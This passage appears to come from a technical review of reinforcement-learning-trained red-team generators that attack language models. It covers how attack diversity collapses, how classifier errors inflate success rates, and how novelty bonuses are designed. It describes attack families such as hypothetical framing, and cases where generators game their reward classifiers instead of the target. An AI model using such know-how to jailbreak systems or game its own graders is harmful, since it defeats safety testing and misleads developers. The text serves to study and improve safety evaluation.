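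Researchers outside red teaming have also traced the loss of variety to reinforcing successes. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO and tracked its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy usually fell sharply, and the model's responses became less varied as it fell. Tokens in successful answers caused most of the fall. Repeated updates on the same batch sped it up, and less varied training problems made it worse, which may matter for red-team generators that train on a small fixed set of goals.

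Jin and colleagues prevented entropy from falling with a bonus that switched on whenever it dropped below its starting level, and accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried similar token-level remedies on their red-team generator and found that they did not make the attacks more varied. A generator can vary its wording considerably while telling the same story, so entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next word, may stay high even when the attacks lack variety.

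### Measuring the variety of ideas

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026), also at Microsoft, set out to reproduce the narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported. To measure variety without relying on shared words, Tava used a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists.

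The goals came from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests, each of which Tava calls a behaviour. For each of 26 behaviours outside the training set, the generator writes eight attacks, which make 28 pairs. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance over the pairs for behaviour $b$ after $u$ updates of the generator. Attack diversity retention is then

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

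Retention is the average distance between a trained generator's attacks on the same behaviour, divided by the same average for the untrained generator. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is lost. In one run the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143, a retention of about 0.64. The comparison stays within a behaviour because attacks on unrelated topics would look varied even if the generator used the same trick for all of them.

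Trained generators write longer attacks, and longer texts tend to lie closer together under this encoder even before training, so some of the apparent narrowing could be an effect of length. Before training, the average distance was 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third of pairs and 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest. Tava therefore also sorted the pairs into three bands by length, compared the trained and untrained generators within each band, and averaged the results. This correction is rough because the top band has no upper limit, and in two of the three runs it contained at least 92% of the trained generator's pairs from the eleventh update on.

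A measure based on wording detected no narrowing. In a follow-up experiment, Tava listed the three-word sequences in the first 120 words of each attack and calculated, for each pair of attacks, the share of sequences that appeared in only one of the two. The average was 0.95 at the first iteration and stayed within 4% of that value throughout training. The measure could hardly change, because attacks on the same behaviour shared few three-word sequences to begin with. Two 60-word attacks with the same four-word opening and nothing else in common share two sequences out of 114 and score 0.98, so a generator could begin every attack the same way without changing the score much. Wording had been more useful in 2022, when the repeated word "invisible" revealed the narrowing of Perez and colleagues' generator.

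### Three runs that lost over a third of their spread

For the reproduction, Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter generator against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The reward was 1 if a public classifier from the HarmBench benchmark labelled the attack a success, and 0 otherwise. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.005. In each iteration the generator wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours, 1,536 in all, and then trained on up to 512 of them. After every second iteration, Tava trained Phi-4-mini to refuse attacks that had succeeded. Tava also added four safeguards against known side effects of GRPO, including a bias towards long outputs, so that these effects would not be mistaken for a loss of variety.

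After 24 iterations, the three runs retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of the untrained generator's spread, or 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 after correcting for length. At the same time, the share of the 26 behaviours for which the generator's first attack succeeded rose from 4% to 85% in the first run, 0% to 58% in the second and 0% to 77% in the third. Tava measured success against the original target so that changes in the defender would not affect the comparison.

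Spread first rose to 1.41 times its original value in one run and 1.66 times in another, then fell below 0.75 for the first time between the tenth and twelfth iterations. The small calculation with families A and B shows one way this could happen, since both families gained before A displaced B. Over a whole run, spread and success moved in opposite directions, but both also changed with training time, so their correlation doesn't show which drives the other.

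The kinds of attack changed too. An automatic labeller assigned each successful attack to the nearest of seven families. Requests framed as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of successes in the first three iterations and 63% in the last three. Requests for the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% to 16%.

However, the runs did not all end in one family. In the first run, 79% of the final successes were hypothetical, while in the third they were divided among four families, none with more than 32%. Both runs lost about the same amount of spread, so the attacks must also have become more alike within families. Tava later found direct evidence of this in one run, where the mix of families became more even while the average distance between attacks of the same family fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

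Tava fixed the main criterion before training, but ended the experiment partly for budget reasons and after seeing that spread had fallen below the 0.75 threshold. Stopping at that point makes the reported intervals somewhat too favourable. The three runs agree closely, but they all use the same 26 test behaviours, encoder and classifier.

### Six possible causes

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava's follow-up, looks for the point in the training loop where the narrowing begins. The defender might learn to refuse most attacks, leaving only a few kinds that work. Some attacks might succeed more often against any version of the target. The reward might reinforce successful attacks until they crowd out the rest. The random selection of 512 attacks for each update might favour some kinds, or a few very large updates might push the generator into a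 narrow range of attacks. The measure of diversity might also be misleading.

Tava ran three training conditions once each, all from the same random seed. One repeated the co-training, one kept the target frozen, and one repeated the co-training at half the generator's learning rate.

| | Frozen target | Co-trained | Co-trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread retained at iteration 12 | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
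| Spread retained at iteration 24 | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |
| The same, corrected for length | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| First iteration below 0.75 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Successful attacks at iteration 12 | 61% | 50% | 16% |
| Successful attacks at iteration 24 | 67% | 84% | 53% |

The generator narrowed sooner against a frozen target than with co-training and ended at about the same level, so narrowing does not require a changing defender. Tava concludes that defender updates delay narrowing by about six iterations. At iteration 12 the generator had retained 0.496 of its spread with the frozen target and 0.891 with co-training, but the evidence for a delay is weaker than that gap implies. The three earlier co-trained runs had retained 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 by then, so 0.891 is the highest of four values. The frozen-target run also had an unusually large second update, which moved the generator away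 from the base model by an average divergence of 2,562, when most updates stayed below 3. The spread of the frozen and co-trained runs already differed by 0.16 in the first two iterations, when their settings were identical because the defender had not yet changed.

The half-rate run had no violent updates and still lost 30% of its spread, so narrowing doesn't require them. It kept nearly all of its variety at iteration 12 largely because it had learned less by then, when its success rate was 16%. When Tava compared the runs at points where 40% to 60% of their attacks succeeded, the half-rate generator was less varied than the co-trained one. The random selection of attacks can't be the cause of the narrowing, because the selected attacks were as varied as the full set.

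### Why a small advantage is enough

Successful attacks were less varied than attacks in general from the first iteration. At each of the 72 updates in the three earlier runs, the average distance between successes was smaller than the average distance between all valid attacks. In the three new runs, the distance between successes was 70% to 93% as large. A random selection of attacks would have about the same average distance as the whole set, so the successes must have something in common. The 72 comparisons come from only three generators, each changing gradually, so they are much weaker evidence than 72 independent comparisons would be.

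Tava also matched each new attack with the most similar one written for the same behaviour in the previous iteration. Over iterations 2 to 12, an attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if its match had succeeded. The difference was about the same in all three runs and did not shrink noticeably after a defender update.

A common opening spread in the same way. The most frequent four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of the training attacks during iterations 7 to 11 of the co-trained run, and in 83% to 88% during iterations 21 to 24. Yet attacks with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time over the last six iterations, compared with 62% for attacks with the common one.

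GRPO can turn a ten-point difference in success rate into near-total dominance by one opening because it reinforces an attack only when it scores above its group's average. Suppose 85% of a group's attacks use the common opening and succeed 62% of the time, while the rest succeed 52% of the time. The average is 60.5% and the standard deviation is about 0.49. An attack with another opening then has an average advantage of (0.52 − 0.605)/0.49, or about −0.17, so training makes it less probable even though it works more than half the time. Tava measured −0.12 to −0.18 for such attacks over iterations 17 to 21. By then, the common opening's advantage was close to zero, consistent with the same calculation.

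In the co-trained run, attacks on different behaviours also became more alike. The average distance between them fell from 0.232 to 0.136, so the generator was using much the same approach for every goal. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar effect in question answering, where a model that had settled on its answers to solved questions also gave fewer distinct answers to questions it had not yet solved. Such narrowing hurts red teaming because a new approach is most useful on the goals where the usual one fails.

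### What remains conjecture

Tava shows that the generator narrowed with a fixed target, with small updates, and after a correction for length. It proposes that some attacks have a lasting advantage, which a reward for success alone amplifies. The mathematics of Lochab and colleagues and the measured advantages support this explanation, but the experiment did not test it. All three runs used the same reward, so they do not show what a different reward would have done. Tava also did not measure whether an update made a given successful attack more probable, which is the central step in the explanation.

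The three earlier runs fit this explanation poorly. If reinforcement works family by family, an attack family that is over-represented among the successes of one iteration should grow in the next. The correlation between over-representation and growth was 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in those runs, compared with 0.30 to 0.65 in the newer runs. The seven families may be too coarse to capture the patterns that the generator repeats, or the explanation may be incomplete.

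Both studies have a single author and use one encoder, and the follow-up ran each condition only once. The follow-up's plan covered only 12 iterations, so the results at iteration 24 and most of the analysis of causes are exploratory, with no correction for multiple comparisons. Each defender update was only about 12 optimisation steps, and training the defender harder might have changed the outcome.

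The source of the lasting advantage is also unknown. The target may have a real weakness to hypothetical requests, or the classifier may be more likely to mark replies to such requests as harmful. A single classifier decided whether each attack succeeded, and no person checked its decisions. A second classifier, human review of a sample, and replaying the attacks against another target could help separate the two explanations.

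## Successes that are errors of the classifier

A generator's success can come from a weak target or a lenient classifier. As the target gets safer, the classifier becomes the more likely explanation, because real failures become rarer while the classifier keeps making mistakes at about the same rate.

### When real failures are rare

Suppose a target model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, and a good classifier catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Out of a million replies, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless replies, so only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 flagged replies are actually harmful.

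In general, if a share $\pi$ of replies is harmful, the classifier catches a share $s$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Keeping the same classifier and changing only the target gives:

| Harmful replies | Real flags per million replies | False flags per million replies | Share of flags that are real |
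|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The target is ten times safer in the last row than in the row above it, but the flag rate falls only from 0.109% to 0.101%. A developer who tracked only the attack success rate would see almost no improvement.

Training makes this worse, because a classifier's errors cluster on particular kinds of reply and so reward the attacks that draw those replies out.

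Suppose that all the false successes come from one family of attacks, which the untrained generator writes 100 times in 100,000 tries, and all the real ones come from another, which it writes 9 times in 100,000. Every attack in either family earns a reward of 1. At the start, false successes outnumber real ones by 11 to 1, so 8% of successes are real. Under the equations used earlier for families A and B, with no KL penalty, the ratio grows to about 300 to 1 by the time half of all attacks succeed, and only 0.3% of successes are real. An ideally trained generator under a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 11 to 1, but about 92% of the logged successes would still be false.

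Sampling adds to the imbalance. In rounds of 1,536 attacks, the number in Tava's experiment, the generator would produce one or two false successes per round on average, but a real one only about once every seven rounds. It could therefore settle on the false family before it is ever rewarded for the real one.

### Three classifiers for false statements

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, ran the same training procedure with three different classifiers, so differences between the results should come mostly from the classifiers. They aimed to make a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 state falsehoods. They trained the generator, GPT-2 Large, with PPO on the classifier's score plus a bonus for variety.

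One classifier was trained on CREAK, a public dataset of about 11,500 claims marked true or false. Researchers usually build a reward this way, from data that someone else collected for another purpose.

For another, the team started with statements from the target model. They asked GPT-3 for interesting facts, kept 20,000 of its statements, and paid two contractors to judge each one. They found that many statements were opinions, or too vague or obscure to judge, so they added a third label, "neither", to "true by common knowledge" and "false by common knowledge". The contractors labeled 60% of the statements true, 22% false and 18% neither.

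The last classifier was trained on the same 20,000 statements, but with labels from ChatGPT instead of the contractors. ChatGPT's labels matched the contractors' on only 54% of the statements.

| Source of the labels | CREAK | Contractors | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements recognised in validation | 75% | 44% | 63% |
| Target's statements flagged as false before training | 61% | 30% | 17% |
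| Target's replies flagged as false after training | 95% | 74% | 76% |
| Typical replies after training | Abuse and violence | Garbled political claims | Abuse, or strings resembling code |

The CREAK classifier flagged 95% of replies as false, the best result by score, but Casper and colleagues found that the replies had no apparent tendency to be untrue. Most were abusive or described violent events, and made no claim that could be true or false. The generator had learned to elicit such text because the classifier labeled it false.

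A classifier with only two labels has to assign one of them to every input, even an insult or half a sentence. This may explain part of the failure, but it can't explain all of it, because the classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels had a "neither" option too, and the generator trained against it still produced abuse and code-like nonsense. The two three-label classifiers were trained on the same statements and differed only in who had labelled those statements.

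The CREAK classifier labeled 61% of the target's ordinary statements false, while the contractors labeled 22% false. Comparing a classifier's flag rate on ordinary output with a human count of the same output takes little effort, and here it would have exposed the problem before training began.

### How far to trust the 74%

Casper and colleagues count the run with the contractors' labels as a success. Its generators converged on American politics, often mentioning the two main parties, Obama and Russia, and drew replies on subjects associated with misinformation. Hardly any of the classifier's "false" training examples were political. None mentioned Republicans, and one each concerned Democrats, Obama and Putin. Casper and colleagues conclude that the classifier had generalised and correctly learned that the target's political statements were often false.

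A classifier that misjudged a subject it had barely seen could also produce these numbers. The 74% comes from the same classifiers that supplied the reward, and the paper reports no human labels for the replies that the trained generators drew out. On validation data these classifiers recognised 44% of false statements and only 19% of the "neither" ones, although this third label was meant to make them harder to exploit.

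By a rough calculation, the rise in flagged replies from 30% to 74% could have come with only a small rise in false ones. If 22% of the target's ordinary statements were false and the classifiers recognised 44% of those, correct flags would cover about 10 of the 30 percentage points flagged before training, and the other 12 points of false statements would be among the 70 left unflagged. If flagged and unflagged replies were each false at the same rates after training, about 28% of all replies would be false, against 22% at the start. The estimate relies on validation figures, and the classifiers probably did better on statements they had trained on. Training may also have raised or lowered either rate.

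The printed examples are not enough to tell whether the successes are classifier errors. Several of the ten political replies break off mid-sentence or dissolve into unrelated words, and contractors were told to label ungrammatical sentences and sentences without context "neither". Some others read like partisan falsehoods. Labelling a random sample of replies for a few hours would have been enough to decide.

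In a footnote, Casper and colleagues say that the classifier's accuracy matters less than whether it gives a suitable reward. Their results support this, because the two classifiers that scored better on false statements were easier to exploit. (Each had its own validation labels, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.) Validation accuracy measures performance on text like the training data, but the generator is trained to produce different text. A good validation score therefore can't show that a classifier will give a suitable reward, though a poor score still matters.

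### Bland replies with high toxicity scores

The GPT-3 model in Casper's study had little training to avoid falsehoods, so real failures were probably common. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, attacked a much safer model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's LLaMA 2. Meta had reported that this model gave toxic replies to 0% of a standard set of prompts. Hong and colleagues trained a 137-million-parameter GPT-2 to generate attacks, with extra reward for novel ones. The classifier Meta had used to get its figure labeled the replies to 196 of GPT-2's prompts as toxic.

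The main text prints four of those replies, with toxicity scores of 94%, 88%, 85% and 51%. In the first, someone asks about being a doctor, and the model replies that a medical career isn't realistic for a language model. The others say that a question about a Chinese cook makes no sense, that children can't do anything for their parents, and that college football is not a real activity. An appendix prints ten more, scored from 67% to 99%. The reply with the highest score, 99%, explains that cats can't be friends with humans. Another, which correctly rejects an inappropriate question, scores 97%.

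None of the fourteen would strike most readers as toxic. They are bad answers, and some are plainly false (for example, that cats and dogs cannot live in the same house), so the generator did find a fault in the target. But the experiment counted a lack of accuracy and good sense as toxicity.

These replies may come from the target's instructions, which told the model to be safe and respectful and, if a question made no sense or was not factually coherent, to explain why. Ten of the fourteen replies do so in nearly the same words. The generator seems to have learned to ask slightly odd questions that set off this stock explanation, which the classifier scored as toxic. One guess is that the classifier did so because it was trained on a dataset of implicit hate speech. Sentences about what some group cannot do are presumably common there, and the stock explanation often says that a child,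 a cat or a cook cannot do something.

The paper prints only fourteen of the 196 replies, so it is an inference that these successes are classifier errors. Some of the other 182 may be truly toxic. But Hong and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate their result, so they probably included the clearest ones.

Hong and colleagues say that the LLaMA 2 run used the same setup as their main experiments with instruction-following targets, which had 40,000 attacks each. If it also used 40,000 attacks, the 196 successes are about one attack in 200. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 would also report about the same number of successes against a target that never gave a harmful one.

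Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people, including themselves and coworkers, to attack the model for five minutes each. None of the 100 attempts produced a reply that scored above 50%. The researchers take this as a sign that automated red teaming is strong. The result fits at least as well with the automated successes being classifier errors, since people trying to provoke an insult would have no reason to ask harmless questions, such as whether their cat was a good friend.

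They tested whether the generator was overfitting to its classifier, but on a different target, Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model without LLaMA 2's safety training. On Dolly's replies, the reward classifier's scores correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with those of two other toxicity classifiers. They also had GPT-4 label 3,000 replies from each red-teaming method, and report that it agreed with 71% of the reward classifier's flags. The table beside that figure doesn't match it. As labelled, the table shows both models marking 23.6% of replies as toxic and the reward classifier alone marking another 20.9%, which would put agreement at only 53%. (Agreement does come to 71% if the 52.0% of replies labelled "not toxic" by both were really toxic by both, so either the labels or the summary must be wrong.) GPT-4 therefore rejected between 29% and 47% of the flags, even though its definition of toxic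 included anything impolite or scary. Dolly also fails often, so the proportion of real flags should be lower for LLaMA 2, for the reason given in the table of base rates.

### When the generator ignores its goal

Two scores for the same reply can disagree without either being wrong. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained generators the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. They gave each attack a specific goal, which a language model had extracted from a public dataset of human red-teaming conversations. A reply counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation classifier scored it at least one half in any category of harm. Separately, a language model answered a yes-or-no question written for that goal, such as whether the reply gave the requested explanation.

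Plain reinforcement learning, with the moderation score as its reward, succeeded 96% of the time as measured by the moderation classifier, but 0% of the time as measured by the check of the assigned goal.

The printed attacks explain the result of zero. Given two unrelated goals, one about violence on the road and one about stirring up quarrels, the generator wrote the identical question for both, asking for help staging a fake cybercrime for a film. It was still writing that question on its tenth attempt at each goal. The generator's prompt named the goal, but its reward did not depend on it, so the generator learned in training to ignore the goal.

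The 0% therefore doesn't measure classifier error. A reply about the film could contain harmful detail, in which case the moderation flag is right and the attack only failed to produce what it was assigned. The reply could also be harmless fiction that uses crime vocabulary, in which case the flag is a false positive. The two scores can't distinguish these cases, and no person graded the replies.

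Beutel and colleagues added the goal check to the reward by averaging its score with the moderation score. Their generators then passed the goal check only 15% of the time in one version and 3% in others, while still satisfying the moderation classifier 79% to 89% of the time. Under averaging, an attack that always satisfies the moderation classifier and ignores the goal earns 0.5 on every goal in the training set, whereas satisfying the goal check takes a different attack for each goal. Multiplying the scores would give an attack that ignores the goal no reward. Beutel and colleagues mention this option but did not test it. Bullwinkel and colleagues later multiplied by a score for matching the goal, which has the same effect.

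The conflict disappeared in a companion experiment on planted instructions, where the goal check was the only measure of success in the reward. The generators succeeded on 32% to 42% of attempts at new goals, compared with 2% for the untrained model. But the same kind of check supplied the reward in training and graded the test, so a failed attack that it wrongly passed in training would also pass in the test.

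Beutel and colleagues warn that a generator may appear successful because it exploits a weakness in the grader rather than in the target. They call this problem open and worthy of deep study. They report that narrower, goal-specific checks seemed to reduce it, but describe the evidence as anecdotal.

### Do varied rewards prevent exploitation?

In April 2026, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* gave this hunch some support. A team at NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter generator on fifteen kinds of goal at once, with more than 36,000 different prompts. For each goal, a large language model wrote a rubric listing what a reply must contain to count as a success, and a judge model applied it. The team found no significant examples of reward hacking, meaning earning reward in ways the designers did not intend.

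In earlier trial runs, the team trained a generator for one goal at a time, with a single automatic detector as the reward, and saw simpler attacks and more reward hacking. They suggest that detailed prompts and varied rubrics restrain the generator.

The explanation is plausible. A quirk in one rubric can raise the reward only on that rubric's share of the batch, so it influences the generator less than a quirk in a classifier that scores everything. This protection is limited, however, because one judge model applies all the rubrics. If that judge overrated long, detailed replies, for example, the error would raise the reward on every goal.

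The two sets of runs are far from a clean comparison because they differ in the number of goals, the prompts and the type of grader. The single detectors came from garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, and they are fixed text patterns, not learned classifiers. Such patterns can be very easy to satisfy. The detector for malicious software looked for code in the reply, and the printed example of a success is an ordinary script for monitoring network traffic, which the target supplied with a warning to get permission first. The team says that some of the behaviour it elicited was broader than the truly dangerous kind. The trial runs therefore show that a crude detector is easy to exploit, but they are weaker evidence about a good learned classifier used alone. "No significant examples" is also a judgment from reading outputs. The paper gives no count, and its limitations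 section says that human evaluation would have been preferable.

On the training goals, with a larger judge applying the rubrics, the best generator's success rate was 85%, up from 34% for the untrained model. On six goals kept out of training and graded by garak's detectors, its success rate was 29%, up from 21%. Some of the skill is probably real, since a generator that had only learned to exploit a quirk of the rubrics should show no gain under a different kind of grader. It is hard to say how much, because the goals changed along with the grader. The success rate on some of the new goals was exactly zero because the automatic rewriting of the goals had drifted away from what the detector checks for.

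### Harms that the classifier misses

False positives appear in the log of successes, where a reader can find them. Harmful responses that the classifier misses do not appear there, and they count against the attacks that caused them. In a group of 16 with four flagged successes, GRPO gives such an attack an advantage of −0.58, the same as a real failure, so training never steers the search towards similar attacks.

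The subjects a generator settles on therefore depend on what the classifier can recognise as well as where the target is weak. Casper's classifier missed 56% of the false statements in its validation data. If the target had been worst on medical claims and the classifier had been poor at spotting false ones, the generator would still have settled on politics, and the omission would not have been visible in the results.

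Finding missed harms by hand is impractical when they are rare. In the example of a million replies, the classifier misses 10 harmful ones among the roughly 999,000 it leaves unflagged, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 replies to find one. This gets harder late in training, because the generator has stopped writing the attacks that led to the missed harms.

At these rates, lowering the classifier's threshold to reduce false negatives, as Perez and colleagues suggested, adds many false positives for each extra failure it finds. Suppose a lower threshold lets the classifier catch 99% of harmful replies but makes it wrongly flag one harmless reply in 100. In a million replies, it would catch nine more harmful replies and wrongly flag about 9,000 more harmless ones.

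Casper and colleagues raise a more basic objection to relying on a ready-made classifier. If a classifier can already recognise a harm, a developer could use it to filter the target's training data or its replies, and red teaming adds little. Hong and colleagues answer that filtering replies in use takes extra computation, since the target may have to write several before one passes, and that finding failures beforehand lets the developer train them away. Both points can be true, but the objection is strongest where a filter is in place. The failures that then reach users are by definition the ones the classifier misses, and a generator trained on that classifier's score is not rewarded for finding them. Developers can also reward a generator for harmful text that a classifier misses, so that it searches for the classifier's errors.

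### Checks for classifier error

The easiest check is to read a random sample of the flagged replies. If reviewers read 100 flags and find eight real failures, the true share is probably between 4% and 15%, which is precise enough for a developer to conclude that the success rate means very little. Reviewers need to sample from the end of training as well as the beginning, because a classifier that was reliable on the generator's early attacks may be unreliable on its later ones. Labels collected before training, like those from Casper's contractors, can't cover attacks that the generator produces later.

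Human labelers also disagree. Casper's two contractors gave the same label to 60.5% of the statements and contradicted each other, one saying true and the other false, on 11.7%. Whether a statement is false by common knowledge is unusually hard to judge, and agreement on whether a reply contains a stranger's address should be much higher. Still, when two careful readers contradict each other on a tenth of cases, a classifier error rate of a few per cent has no clear meaning.

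A second classifier costs less than human reviewers and can check every reply, but its value depends almost entirely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If both classifiers have the error rates from the opening example and their errors are independent, then out of a million replies they both flag about 81 real failures and one false one, so nearly 99% of the joint flags are real. If the second classifier repeats half of the first one's false flags, the joint flags include 81 real failures and 500 false ones, and only 14% are real. In either case, counting only joint flags misses 19 harmful replies, compared with 10 for one classifier alone.

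The correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 that Hong and colleagues report are therefore weak reassurance, because two classifiers can also agree when both have learned the same bias from similar data. Casper's experiments offer better evidence. The classifier trained on contractors' labels did not classify as false the printed replies that fooled the CREAK classifier and the ChatGPT-labelled one. The team had built all three in the same way, so the different labels apparently produced different errors. However, the team did not do the reverse check of running the other two classifiers on the replies behind the 74%.

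A second classifier also stops being a useful check if the trainer adds it to the reward, because the generator will then learn to satisfy both. The most informative arrangement therefore keeps at least one judge out of the reward and tracks both the reward and the held-out score through training. If both rise, the generator is probably finding real failures, or errors that both judges share. If only the reward rises, something is wrong, but the fault may be in the goal rather than the grader, as with Beutel's zero. Someone has to read the replies to tell which it is.

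Casper and colleagues did something close to this in a smaller experiment on toxic language. They used an existing toxicity classifier in place of a human and trained new classifiers on its labels. They rewarded the generator with the new classifiers and graded the results with the original one, which marked 31% of the replies as toxic, up from less than 1% without the attacks. The gain carried over to a classifier outside the reward, but the reward classifiers had been trained to imitate that classifier and may have copied its errors.

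A held-out judge's scores can become less reliable if a team uses them to choose among saved versions of a generator. Keeping the version with the best score selects for the judge's mistakes, though more weakly than training against the judge would. The NVIDIA team chose its best version with the same judge that produced the 85% figure, but on a separate set of prompts, and it used garak's detectors only for the goals it had held back.

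## Rewards for attacks that differ from earlier ones

A reward for success alone does not train a generator to vary its attacks, so some trainers add a bonus for attacks that differ from others. The bonus requires a measure of difference and a set of attacks to compare against. Generators have learned to score well on the measure with attacks a reader would not call new.

### Distance between attacks in the same batch

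Casper and colleagues used such a bonus when they trained generators to draw out toxic or false text. They took the target's embedding of each attack, the list of numbers with which the model represents the text, and rewarded the generator for cosine distance between attacks in the same batch. They describe the term only in words, but the natural formula for attack $x_i$ in a batch of $n$ is

$$D(x_i) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \left(1 - \cos\left(\phi(x_i), \phi(x_j)\right)\right)$$

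where $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of $x$.

Without this term, the generator repeated itself in both experiments. Against GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it wrote little but the words "would" and "you", and a toxicity classifier marked none of the replies as toxic, compared with 31% with the term. Against GPT-3, it produced the same attack in 61 of 100 samples.

The first of these collapses is hard to explain as an early success crowding out other attacks, because the repeated text never succeeded. The generator may instead have found text that scored highly with the classifiers used for its reward but not with the classifier used to grade the results. Either way, the bonus helped the generator find successful attacks as well as vary them.

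Rewarding the average distance between attacks gives the generator little incentive to produce more than a handful of different ones. Suppose it divides a large batch equally among $k$ attacks, repeating each word for word, and any two different attacks have distance 1. A random pair has a $1/k$ chance of being the same attack, so the average distance is about $1 - 1/k$. Going from one attack to two raises the average from 0 to 0.5, and going from two to ten raises it to 0.9, but going from ten to a hundred adds only 0.09.

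Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some mode collapse remained even with the diversity term. They print five attacks from each of two GPT-3 runs. All five from one run begin with Republicans accusing someone, and all five from the other begin with Obama. The term also compares attacks only within a batch, so a generator could write the same set of attacks in every batch and still receive the full bonus.

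### Comparing each attack with all earlier ones

Hong and colleagues instead compared each new attack with every attack the generator had written since training began. They borrowed the idea from curiosity-driven exploration, a branch of reinforcement learning that rewards a program for reaching situations it has not met before. Their generator reads an input $z$, which in most of their experiments is a list of three ordinary instructions from a public dataset, and writes the next item as its attack $x$. The full objective is

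$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid z)\right) - \lambda_E \log p(x \mid z) + \lambda_B B_{\text{BLEU}}(x) + \lambda_C B_{\cos}(x) \right]$$

Here $R(y)$ is the toxicity score of the target's reply $y$, and the KL penalty works as before. The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus. It is larger for attacks the generator was less likely to write, which encourages the generator to spread its probability over many attacks.

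The last two terms are novelty rewards. $B_{\text{BLEU}}$ is minus the attack's word overlap with all earlier attacks, measured as in self-BLEU over several lengths of word sequence. $B_{\cos}$ measures similarity of meaning with a sentence encoder:

$$B_{\cos}(x) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \cos\left(\phi(x), \phi(x')\right)$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of earlier attacks. (The paper prints a sum, but it also says that the reward is bounded like the toxicity score, which implies an average.) Both novelty rewards had a weight of 1, the entropy bonus 0.01 and the KL penalty only 0.001.

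The entropy bonus changes what the KL penalty does. Collecting the terms in $\log p$ gives

$$-\beta \log \frac{p}{p_0} - \lambda_E \log p = -(\beta + \lambda_E) \log p + \beta \log p_0$$

so if the novelty rewards stayed fixed, the ideal generator would be

$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\, \exp\left(\frac{R + \lambda_B B_{\text{BLEU}} + \lambda_C B_{\cos}}{\beta + \lambda_E}\right)$$

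With these weights, the exponent on $p_0$ is 1/11. If two attacks earn the same reward but the reference model writes one a thousand times less often than the other, the generator would write it only about 1.9 times less often. The bonus also makes the generator less sensitive to small differences in reward. A reward gap of 0.01 would favour the better attack by a factor of 22,000 under the KL penalty alone, but by only 2.5 with the bonus.

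Because the red-team model is only weakly tied to the reference model, little keeps its attacks readable. For the instruction experiments, Hong and colleagues therefore used a public detector to estimate the probability that an attack was gibberish, and subtracted that probability from the reward. They report that every method easily learned to get low gibberish scores from the detector.

### What each term contributed

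Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately on a task where the generator continues the first four words of a film review and GPT-2 then continues the generator's text. Each method ran with three random seeds and produced 100,000 attacks.

The entropy bonus slightly increased the variety of meanings and the success rate, but didn't affect the variety of wording. The word-overlap reward increased both kinds of variety. Combining the terms helped further, and using all three produced the most varied attacks, with about the same success rate as plain reinforcement learning. Raising the weight of the entropy bonus to 1 lowered the success rate considerably.

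Tuning the existing controls didn't work as well as novelty rewards. A stronger KL penalty made attacks more varied but less successful, and no value the team tried gave both variety and success. Raising the sampling temperature flattens the generator's probabilities so that it picks unlikely words more often. The team raised it from 0.7 to as high as 2.0, which made attacks more varied, but still far less varied than with novelty rewards.

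Against two instruction-following chatbots, the novelty rewards improved the success rate as well. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful attacks on these chatbots are harder to find, so more exploration helps. In the printed examples for one of them, Dolly, seven of the nine attacks from plain reinforcement learning repeat the same question about the difference between two groups of people. The nine from the full method all differ in wording and request, though five are about sexual acts or prostitution.

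Their comparison also includes a method that they attribute to Casper and colleagues and describe as rewarding variety in the target's replies. Casper and colleagues, however, describe the term as comparing the attacks. The results are therefore weak evidence about Casper's bonus, but they do show what happens when a trainer rewards varied replies. Eight of the nine printed attacks were nearly the same question. The target samples its words, so it answered differently each time, and the generator could earn the reward without changing its attack.

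### Why memory does what randomness cannot

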